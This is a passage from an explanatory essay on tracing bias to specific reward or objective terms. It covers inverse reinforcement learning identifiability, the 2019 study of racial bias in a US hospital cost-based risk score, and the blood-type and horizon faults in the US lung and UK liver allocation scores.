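The finished state needs a potential of zero. If its potential were 5, treating at once would be worth 4.5 and testing first 4.4, so the best choice would change. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the requirement also covers episodes that a trainer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. They add that shaping can change how fast an agent learns, because it works like a shift in the agent's initial estimates of each action's value. In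 their test on a 25-by-25 grid, an agent that started with estimates of zero learned quickly, while agents that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore produce different behaviour, and different gaps, if training stops early.

### How much behaviour reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer a reward from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly how far this can succeed with unlimited data for three kinds of agent.

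For an agent that always takes a best action, and sometimes takes each of them when several tie, the candidates are the very large set of rewards under which the same actions are best in every state. In the waiting-room example, treating at once could earn 1 or −100 and the agent would still test first.

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-run value. A maximum-entropy agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The behaviour of both reveals more about their reward, because how often they make a mistake depends on how much long-run reward it loses. For both, Skalse and colleagues proved that behaviour determines the reward, apart from two kinds of change that leave behaviour the same. These are potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while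 keeping the action's expected reward the same. If a test is equally likely to come back positive or negative, behaviour cannot distinguish a reward of 0 for testing from a reward of +1 for a positive result and −1 for a negative one.

Suppose the triage agent is noisy in this way and treats a patient with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r1 + r2 − k)). At k = 1.5, it treats 62% of the patients who have both a diagnosis and a referral, and 18% of those with neither. At k = 0.5, it treats 82% and 38%. The gap between the groups is 0.18 at both values of k, but an observer who knows how noisy the agent is can now recover k from the treatment rates.

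The weights remain ambiguous. With weights of 2 and 0 on the two terms instead of 1 and 1, every patient gets the same score as before. Yet under 2 and 0, removing the diagnosis term ends the gap and removing the referral term does nothing, while under 1 and 1, removing either cuts it to 0.08 at k = 1.5 and to 0.10 at k = 0.5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition for noisy agents whose reward is a weighted sum of terms. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in the kernel of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss that an analyst minimises to estimate the weights. The kernel consists of the directions in which that loss is flat. For the triage agent the Hessian is a multiple of

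[1 1]
[1 1]

and its kernel contains every multiple of (1, −1). More records will sharpen the estimate of w1 + w2, but they add nothing about w1 − w2.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is missing in the general case. A problem with n states and m actions has n × m rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n × (m − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. Their formula for the candidates is

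f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where λ is the level of noise and v can be any function of the state. The last two parts are potential shaping with Φ = −v. Economists who study human choices have the same problem, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. That is reasonable for a trained system but less so for people, whose past decisions often serve as training data. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider someone who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which fits human behaviour better than a constant γ. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the later benefit is 30. Before joining,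 the person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they may well join. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount like this is generally not enough to identify even the correct optimal policy.

### Narrowing the set of candidates

The most direct remedy is access to the reward code. Anyone who has r1, r2, their weights and k can calculate both columns of the triage table by hand and, for an agent that acts repeatedly, can also split its long-run value by reward term. But an auditor who finds a reward of 1.7 for testing in the code may blame it for the disparity when it is only half of a shaping term. Removing the whole shaping term, including both bonuses and charges, leaves the best policy unchanged, but removing only the bonus changes it.

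An auditor without access to the code may still be able to submit invented patient records. In a one-step rule, dropping a term has the same effect as setting its input to zero for everyone, provided no other term uses that input, so the auditor can resubmit the records with the referral field blank. If the treatments stop, they depended on both terms, and if they continue, the diagnosis term was enough. This test is less reliable if the agent learned its rule from the original population, which included no patients with a diagnosis and no referral. Its response to such a patient may be an accident of training.

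Behaviour under a second discount rate or a second set of dynamics can also help. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two noisy agents with the same reward identifies that reward up to a constant, provided the agents have different discount rates or sufficiently different environments. In the waiting-room example, suppose the clinic retrains the agent with γ = 0.5. Under the original reward, the value of testing first falls to 0.75 and the agent treats at once. Under the shaped reward, with its three numbers held fixed, testing first is worth 1.7 − 0.75 = 0.95 and the agent still tests. Observing whether the retrained agent tests or treats first therefore rules out one of the two rewards.

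Noisy behaviour at the two rates shows that treatment after a test earns 1.5 and that testing earns 1 less than treating at once. It doesn't determine how much testing and treating at once each earn, because this example has too few choices to meet Cao and colleagues' condition. They could earn 0 and 1, or 2 and 3. Deleting the reward for testing changes nothing in the first case but makes the agent treat at once in the second.

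Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a check on the rank of a matrix, which an analyst can run before collecting data. Their version for weighted sums requires the terms to be linearly independent, and the two triage terms are not. They also prove that no number of agents or environments can identify a reward if some part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. A patient's race or sex is usually such a variable. The resulting ambiguity doesn't affect the gap here, because an extra reward that depends only on a patient's group, and not on what the agent does, can't influence any action.

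Recent work suggests that these methods are fragile:

- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied agents whose discount rates the observer doesn't know. In a toy problem with two agents, every pair of rates had a reward that fitted the behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.
- *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not pin down a reward for use in others. The choice of environment matters, since one of its two example layouts yielded a reward that worked in both and the other did not.
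- *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the problem to agents that respond to each other. One fixed pair of policies cannot identify the exact reward when the equations linking policies to rewards have no unique solution, so the paper aims for a reward that approximately preserves the agents' strategic behaviour.

Another approach is to add assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that rarely change over time or depend on a few shared features. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation, a rule that selects one representative from each set of equivalent rewards. A normalisation is useful for forecasting but can mislead an analyst about which term is at fault. Suppose the rule is that one chosen action in each state earns zero, and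 the analyst chooses treatment. The waiting-room reward then becomes 0 for treating at once, 0.35 for testing and 0 for treating after a test. All of the reward now seems to come from testing, which earned nothing in the original.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain a language model's outputs. The spread of the distribution measures the remaining uncertainty, and the method updates the distribution in rounds to reduce it. The paper models the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features and acknowledges that weak features make the reward harder to identify. If two features always coincide, the uncertainty about how to divide the weight between them would stay roughly where the analyst's starting assumptions put it.

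Ablation avoids having to infer from behaviour which term is at fault, but usually only the system's owner can do it. Filling in the triage table takes four versions of the reward when there are two terms, but ten terms have 1,024 combinations. A developer who tests only single removals will miss every case like k = 0.5.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity tolerable when every candidate reward leads to the same result for the purpose at hand. Ambiguity is therefore tolerable for measuring the current gap, because D depends on the policy, which is the same for all the candidates. It is also tolerable for forecasting the gap for as long as the patients and the system stay the same.

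Adding a new term is often safe too. In a fixed environment, shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so a fairness penalty has the same effect on the best policy whichever shaped version of the reward the developer starts from. But the developer must know the size of the original rewards. An extra penalty of 1 per treatment stops all treatment at k = 1.5 and none at k = 0.5, and the behaviour of an agent that never makes mistakes does not show which will happen. Removing an existing term is harder, because the developer must know how much of it the reward contains.

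The ambiguity also matters when a system is used in a new environment. Suppose a second hospital installs the triage agent. Diagnoses are as common there as in the first hospital, but only 10% of each group have a referral, and all of those patients have a diagnosis. At k = 1.5 the agent treats 10% of each group and the gap is zero, but at k = 0.5 it treats everyone with a diagnosis and the gap is still 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the result of an action, a reward inferred from behaviour can take essentially any value wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones. In the earlier example of +1 for a positive test and −1 for a negative one, testing earns an average of 0 when results are evenly split and 0.6 when 80% are positive.

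Assigning blame is difficult for the same reason, even if nothing changes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish between copying an agent, for which any reward that reproduces its behaviour will do, and understanding its motives, which requires the true reward. A clinic that wants to know whether its diagnosis term is at fault needs the true reward. If r1 and r2 encoded the same fact, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, the clinic could judge them together. But a diagnosis and a referral are different facts that happen to coincide in this population, and the clinic may have good reason to keep one and drop the other.

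## A health-risk score in US hospitals: replacing the prediction target

In the triage example, an observer who saw only the agent's decisions could not tell which reward term was at fault. By contrast, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had a commercial system's scores, inputs and objective, as well as the patients' later medical records. American health systems and insurers use such scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

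The system uses one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict their total medical costs the next year. It does not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for the programme. If a patient was above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them. The prediction target, or label, takes the place of the reward here. This case does not concern the form of the loss, which created the gap in the hiring test.

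The sample of insured patients from 2013 to 2015 contained 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and made up 19.2% of the people enrolled but only 11.9% of the sample, so group averages alone would not have suggested a bias against them. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2, so the useful comparison is between patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

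### One score, two calibration checks

A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Obermeyer and colleagues ran this check twice on the same scores. The score nearly passed with the next year's costs as Y, but failed with health as Y. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The system therefore predicted its target, cost, about equally well for both groups, so the problem was likely the choice of target.

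They then compared the two outcomes directly and found that, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients, or $1,144 less after adjusting for which illnesses they had. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

A better cost model wouldn't help, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each illness adds $1,800 a year to a patient's costs, but a Black patient costs $1,800 less than a White patient with the same number of illnesses. A White patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four then both cost $5,400, so a perfect cost predictor must give them the same score.

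The second check also needs justifying, because a count of recorded illnesses is itself a proxy for true need. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows that if true need affects the proxy, and race is related to the proxy only through true need, then a score that fails the calibration check on the proxy also fails it on true need. Passing is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real gap. The method requires at least one unbiased proxy, and someone has to use outside knowledge to decide which one that is. If cost were the unbiased measure and the illness count the biased one, the same two results would clear the score.

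Mhasawade and colleagues also trained a cost model on a synthetic dataset, released with the 2019 study to protect patients' privacy. Without race as an input, their model was miscalibrated for both cost and illness. Adding race made costs equal at the 55th percentile but widened the difference in illness. Adding the protected attribute closed the gap in the music-course example because the labels were sound. Here, it makes the model better at predicting cost, which is the wrong target.

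### Replacing the target

To test whether the target caused the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own in the same way on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. None used race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and what share of those patients were Black.

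| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share by 12.6 percentage points. The models differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients. A health system that switched from total cost to chronic conditions would lose some accuracy on total spending but almost none on avoidable spending.

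The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes instead from a simulation that swapped patients across the 97th percentile of the commercial score. It replaced healthier White patients above that line with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps were based on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when choosing whom to enrol. A retrained model can use only the previous year's claims.

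The exchange also never admits a White patient from below the line. For example, two White patients with one and two illnesses might hold the only places, while two Black patients with three and four illnesses and two White patients with five and six are left out. The exchange would give both places to the Black patients, but a ranking by illness would give them to the White patients with five and six illnesses. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the calibration gap, and the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

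The starting points also differ, although the commercial score and the researchers' own model both predicted total cost. Black patients made up 17.7% of the highest-risk group under the commercial score and 14.1% under the researchers' model. The company trained its model on national data and the researchers trained theirs on data from one hospital, so details other than the target can evidently change the result by a few percentage points.

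### How much the retraining established

Because only the target varied among the three models, it must account for the difference in the racial make-up of their high-risk groups. This answers the reward question from the first section for those models, and the researchers did not have to infer the objective from behaviour because they could read it. The manufacturer of the commercial system partly tested whether the result carries over to that system. In a sample of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then kept its sample, inputs and training process but replaced future cost as the target with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is close to a pure ablation of the real system, but the measure used to compare the models,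 chronic conditions, overlaps with the new target, which would favour the new model.

Doctors' judgement did little to offset the target's effect on who was enrolled. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If it had enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). If it had enrolled the same number of people by predicted illness, the figure would have been 29.2%.

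Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why equally sick Black patients cost less, including transport, jobs and child care that make appointments hard to keep, discrimination by doctors, and mistrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that those with Black doctors took up more preventive care. They could not tell from their data how much each cause contributed to the $1,801 cost gap, but they didn't need to know this to test a different target.

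Calling cost the wrong target requires a standard, and the study uses health. The manufacturer had a reason to choose cost, since the programme exists partly to save money. But according to the study, care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, while raising spending on things like primary care. Total cost is thus a doubtful target even for a health system that cares only about its budget. Such a system would have reason to predict avoidable cost instead, which gives a Black share of 21.0%. A system that cares about illness would prefer to predict illness, which gives 26.7%. Both aims favour replacing total cost, but they lead to corrections of different sizes.

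### Other explanations for the gap

The measured gap could instead reflect differences in how illnesses get recorded. The count of chronic conditions relies on diagnoses, so it can miss illnesses in patients who seldom see a doctor. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, which would tend to hide their illnesses and make the true gap larger than the measured one. But they also had more emergency visits and hospital days, which gave doctors more chances to diagnose them, so the true gap could also be smaller.

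Laboratory results and vital signs partly address the worry about under-recorded illness, because they don't depend on which diagnosis a doctor enters. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using published trials and long-term studies, the paper estimates that the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality. Laboratory values exist only for patients who were tested, but under-recording would have to be very selective to produce the same pattern in all of these measures. Under-recording is a bigger worry for the retrained model, because its target is the number of recorded conditions, so if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the model will miss it too.

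Enrolment in the programme may also change the measurements. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) divides patients in the synthetic data into high and low on cost and on illness. Of the patients with relatively few illnesses, 37% had high costs, but among those enrolled in the programme the figure was 64%. This could be because nurses who watch patients closely order more care for them. But only 452 of the 48,784 observations were of enrolled patients, and the hospital had not chosen them at random, so unrecorded differences between patients might explain the contrast. Guerdan and colleagues think the 2019 conclusions probably still hold, because the 2019 study checked whether the programme affected Black and White patients differently and found that it did not.

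The choice of inputs also matters. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, kept future cost as the target and compared a model with 150 inputs to one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients at every programme size. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, including an input does harm if, once the other inputs are known, it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. For example, if two patients have the same recorded health but one spent more last year, that patient may simply have better access to care, and will probably cost more again without being any sicker.

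So a developer who had to keep the cost target could still have narrowed the gap. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from dropping past costs, because the larger model's demographic inputs seem to have included race, which the commercial system never used. Past spending was harmful because the model was predicting cost, so the target was still part of the problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that extra inputs generally improve predictions when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise.

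### Illness or expected benefit

A more basic objection applies to all three targets. A programme with limited places might reasonably want the patients it can help most, who need not be the most expensive or the most ill. In the notation of the first section, the benefit to a patient with features x is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where Y(1) is the patient's health with the programme and Y(0) their health without it. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that estimating this is the real problem, and that health systems sidestep it by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. Zaccagnino, Girolamo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Benefits Most*, argue against that assumption. A patient at high risk of a hospital stay may be on a course that case management can't change, while one at moderate risk may respond well to early treatment. Their system ranks patients by expected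 improvement, but they have tested it only with simulated treatments and outcomes.

The evidence that higher-risk people benefit more from help is mixed. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that they did benefit more on average in most of the domains it examined, but benefits varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. In an unemployment programme discussed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the predicted length of a person's unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Enrolling sicker people in care management also does them little good if the programme doesn't work for them. A randomised trial in Camden, New Jersey, reported in 2020, found that a well-known care management programme had no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days, according to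 *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*.

Some organisations have started predicting who will respond to a programme, which they call "impactability". *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* describes the approach in North Carolina, and *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* applies it to older patients with high needs and high costs.

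Expected benefit also has problems as a target. Nobody observes the same patient with and without the programme, and according to the comparison of targeting strategies, limited data can make individual benefits hard to predict. The choice of outcome can also bring back the original fault. If benefit means money saved, patients with poor access to care may again receive low scores. Coots, Linn and colleagues describe a similar worry about lung cancer screening in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. Some models rank people by the years of life a scan is expected to add. Because Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, such a model may penalise them for social disadvantage.

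*Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) points out that policymakers may value helping people in great need even when others would gain more. A health system that takes this view can defend chronic illness as its target on moral grounds. But a system that wants the largest total improvement in health can't yet tell from the retraining whether 26.7% is too high or too low.

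### Replications and responses

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same racial bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey to predict high spending. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be specific to one hospital or one company's software. Standard mitigation methods reduced the difference in health between Black and White people in the top tenth of predictions.

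Within days of the study's publication in October 2019, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, asking it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identified the algorithm as Impact Pro. Wyden (2024) noted in a statement for a US Senate hearing on AI in health care that the product came from Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. Obermeyer (2024) testified there that the developers chose their prediction target because the data had no variable called "future health needs". The 2019 paper had described a continuing, unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to bring better health measures into a later version, so the 84% reduction came from a test, not a change already in use.

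Obermeyer and colleagues later published an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which distinguishes algorithms that predict the right target poorly for underserved groups from algorithms that predict the wrong target. They call the second problem label choice bias and write that it was "far more common" in their experience, in a passage quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (Manski, 2021). *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written for models that predict hospital readmission, includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

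Other researchers have looked for ways to compare targets with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests the same three labels on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reports that this is enough to identify the least biased one. The comparison still requires someone to have recorded the alternative labels.

When only the biased record is available, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, show what an analyst must assume to recover the decision that each person deserved. The deserved decision must not depend on group once the relevant facts are known. Any errors in the record must go against the disadvantaged group and in favour of the other. Some variable must also help predict the deserved decision without influencing the errors. In the hospital data, a patient's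 age could serve as this variable only if older patients found it neither easier nor harder than younger ones to get the care they needed.

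## Lung and liver allocation: scores with published terms

Two scoring rules for allocating donor organs, one for lungs in the United States and one for livers in the United Kingdom, are easier to diagnose than the hospital risk score because the authorities publish how they work. Statistical models supply some of the inputs, but the rules themselves are fixed and do not learn while in use. Anyone can see how a term affects a ranking by changing it and recalculating the scores, whereas testing a new target for the hospital risk score meant training a new model. The effect on patients is harder to work out because it also depends on which organs become available, who is waiting and which offers surgeons accept.

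### The lung score and its blood-type points

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation policy, introduced the lung Composite Allocation Score on 9 March 2023. The patient with the most points gets the first offer. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, lists the original weights:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year on the waiting list) | 25 |
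| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Age under 18 | 20 |
| Past donation of an organ | 5 |
| Travel costs | 5 |
| Other effects of distance | 5 |

Patients with blood type O can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients of every other type can accept those lungs too. The previous system usually offered lungs to patients with the donor's own blood type first. The new score dropped that rule and instead gave points according to p, the proportion of donors a patient could not use:

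points = 5 × (100^p − 1) / 99

For type O, p is about 0.50 and the formula gives 0.455 points. Type A patients got 0.0455 points, so type O patients had an advantage over them of only 0.41 points out of 100.

In the first three months, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while those for every other type rose. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. The committee in charge had considered giving blood type more weight, but a 2021 simulation predicted that type O patients would gain from the new system anyway. Swanner reports that analysts later found the simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type.

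A corrected formula took effect on 27 September 2023:

points = 5 × (25^(p/0.5002) − 1) / 24

OPTN's notice *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) lists the new points as 5 for type O, 2.2382 for B, 0.3032 for A and 0 for AB. Type O's advantage over type A rose to 4.70 points. The weight stayed at 5, so strictly the fault was in the term's functional form. In practice, weight and form are hard to separate here, since a weight of 55 on the old curve would also have given type O patients 5 points. The committee considered weights from 0 to 20 and concluded that changing the curve generally helped type O patients more without raising deaths overall.

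### Did the new points cause the improvement?

*Lung Continuous Distribution* (Weiss and Weibel, 2024) compared three periods of about 90 days. The rates in the table are transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting.

| | Old system (Dec 2022–Mar 2023) | Original points (Jun–Sep 2023) | New points (Sep–Dec 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type O transplant rate | 255 | 216 | 243 |
| Type A transplant rate | 329 | 422 | 452 |
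| Difference | 75 | 206 | 209 |
| Type O lungs going to type O patients | 86.4% | 76.6% | 88.8% |

The type O rate rose after the change, but the gap between types O and A did not shrink. The donor records suggest that the new points still worked. Type A patients received 43 fewer transplants from type O donors than in the previous period, as the committee intended, but they received 34 more from type A donors because more type A donors were available. Fewer type A patients were also waiting. These changes in donors and candidates hid the effect of the new points on the gap.

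The last row of the table is a better test of the new points, because it doesn't depend on how many people donate. Type O donors supplied 418 transplants in the period before the change and 402 in the period after. Type O patients received 357 of those 402, compared with the 308 they would have received at the earlier share.

Even this comparison probably overstates the effect of the new points. The share had already recovered from 67.5% in the spring to 76.6% in the summer, before the points changed. Transplants for type O patients had risen from 85 a month to 108 by late May, well before the July monitoring report that revealed the problem. One possible reason is that type O patients who missed out became sicker and so earned more urgency points. Swanner reports that type O patients had more of these points than other patients at the time of transplant, though not when they joined the list.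 Other terms in the score may therefore have partly compensated for the weak one.

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison. It covers about six and a half months on each side of the change and adjusts for urgency, expected survival after transplant, height, antibodies and transplant centre. The type O transplant rate rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%), and no other blood type's rate changed significantly. Type O patients received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of comparable type A patients before the change, and at 0.52 times that same pre-change type A rate afterwards.

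Lyden and colleagues' "before" period starts in March, so it includes the months when type O patients did worst. They repeated the analysis with only the first four months of each period, partly because hospitals might have requested special exceptions for type O patients once the error was known, and got much the same result. That check deals with late exceptions, but the shortened "before" period still starts in March, so it can't rule out a recovery that was already under way. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the policy from the effect of time.

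They also estimated what would have happened if OPTN had used the new points from the start, with the total number of transplants held fixed. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, type A patients 49 fewer and type B patients 10 fewer. Total deaths on the waiting list would have stayed at about 105. Other estimates of the harm use different baselines. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that OPTN put the shortfall at roughly 35 transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated that type O patients had missed 138 transplants because of the error.

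The change also reduced the effect of height, although nobody had altered the height term. Before the change, a patient 175 cm tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 cm tall. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.42. As with the triage agent's two terms, changing one part of the score affected how much another part mattered.

### The gap that remained

In an October 2025 meeting summary, OPTN (2025) compared two years of data under the new points with the last two years of the old system. Transplant rates had risen for every blood type, and deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly for type O patients. But transplant rates had risen more for the other blood types, which widened the gap between type O patients and everyone else.

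Whether this means the term is still wrong depends on its purpose. Lyden and colleagues point out that the score was meant to boost patients who are hard to match, not to equalise transplant rates. In 2025 the committee had the more demanding aim of bringing type O rates closer to the others. It reviewed simulations with blood-type weights from 0 to 50. Higher weights narrowed the gap but did not close it, and they did not noticeably change total deaths or travel distance. Adjusting the curve alone could do little more, because type O patients already received the maximum points the weight allowed.

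Some of the gap might not come from the score. The organisations that recover organs sometimes bypass the ranking, often because time is running out, and they did so more often after the 2023 reform. OPTN found that 87% of type O lungs went to type O patients when allocation followed the ranking, compared with 78% when it did not. These figures are not adjusted for other differences, but they suggest that about 13% of type O lungs would still go to patients with other blood types if every allocation followed the ranking. The simulations could not show how much bypassing contributed to the gap, because their model relied on past data that did not distinguish the two kinds of allocation.

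The next change to the score was made for compliance, not to address blood type. On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and shrink every other weight in proportion, according to OPTN (2025). The lung committee's members were all uneasy about changing the score at that time, but the committee had recommended 15 as the most responsible figure if the Board insisted on acting. The new blood-type weight is 4.7222, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. A public comment on the same OPTN proposal dates the change to 7 May 2026, and OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms it is in force. It expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts or replaces it. RT, a respiratory care magazine, describes modelling in which more weight on distance moved hard-to-match patients, including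 those with type O blood, further down the list.

### The liver score and its five-year horizon

The UK's liver score has a different fault. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began offering most livers nationally instead of regionally. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims, to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme ranks patients by their Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as

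TBS = M2 − M1

M2 is the patient's predicted survival over a five-year period with a particular donor's liver, and M1 is their predicted survival over the same period without a transplant. Neither counts years of life after the fifth.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, argue that this limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Most patients who get a transplant survive the five years, so M2 is about 4.5 years for nearly everyone. The ranking therefore depends mainly on M1, and younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant. A patient group had warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

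Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 60-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. With a horizon of H years, each patient's benefit is

min(H, years with transplant) − min(H, years without)

| Horizon | Age 30 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 4 |
| 10 years | 7 | 9 |
| 20 years | 17 | 14 |
| Lifetime | 32 | 14 |

With a five-year horizon, the older patient goes first, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. The younger patient moves ahead only when the horizon exceeds 17 years.

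The five-year limit only partly explains why the younger patient scores lower. If both patients would live 1 year without a transplant, both would score 4, even though the younger patient would benefit more. The younger patient falls behind because M1 also predicts that they can survive longer without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues quote Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. If that is right, M1's use of age deserves as much scrutiny as the five-year limit.

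Giving the older patient priority can also be defended, because if another liver will arrive within three years, treating the 60-year-old first could save both patients, while treating the 30-year-old first would let the older one die. The scheme's two aims conflict in this example. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than its predecessor, but they suspect that this is because it measures need better or because livers now cross regional boundaries.

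### Patients with cancer

A third kind of fault was in the survival estimates. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) criticized them in *The Lancet*. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the model predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. This raised M1 and lowered the score. In the first three years of the scheme, apart from a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

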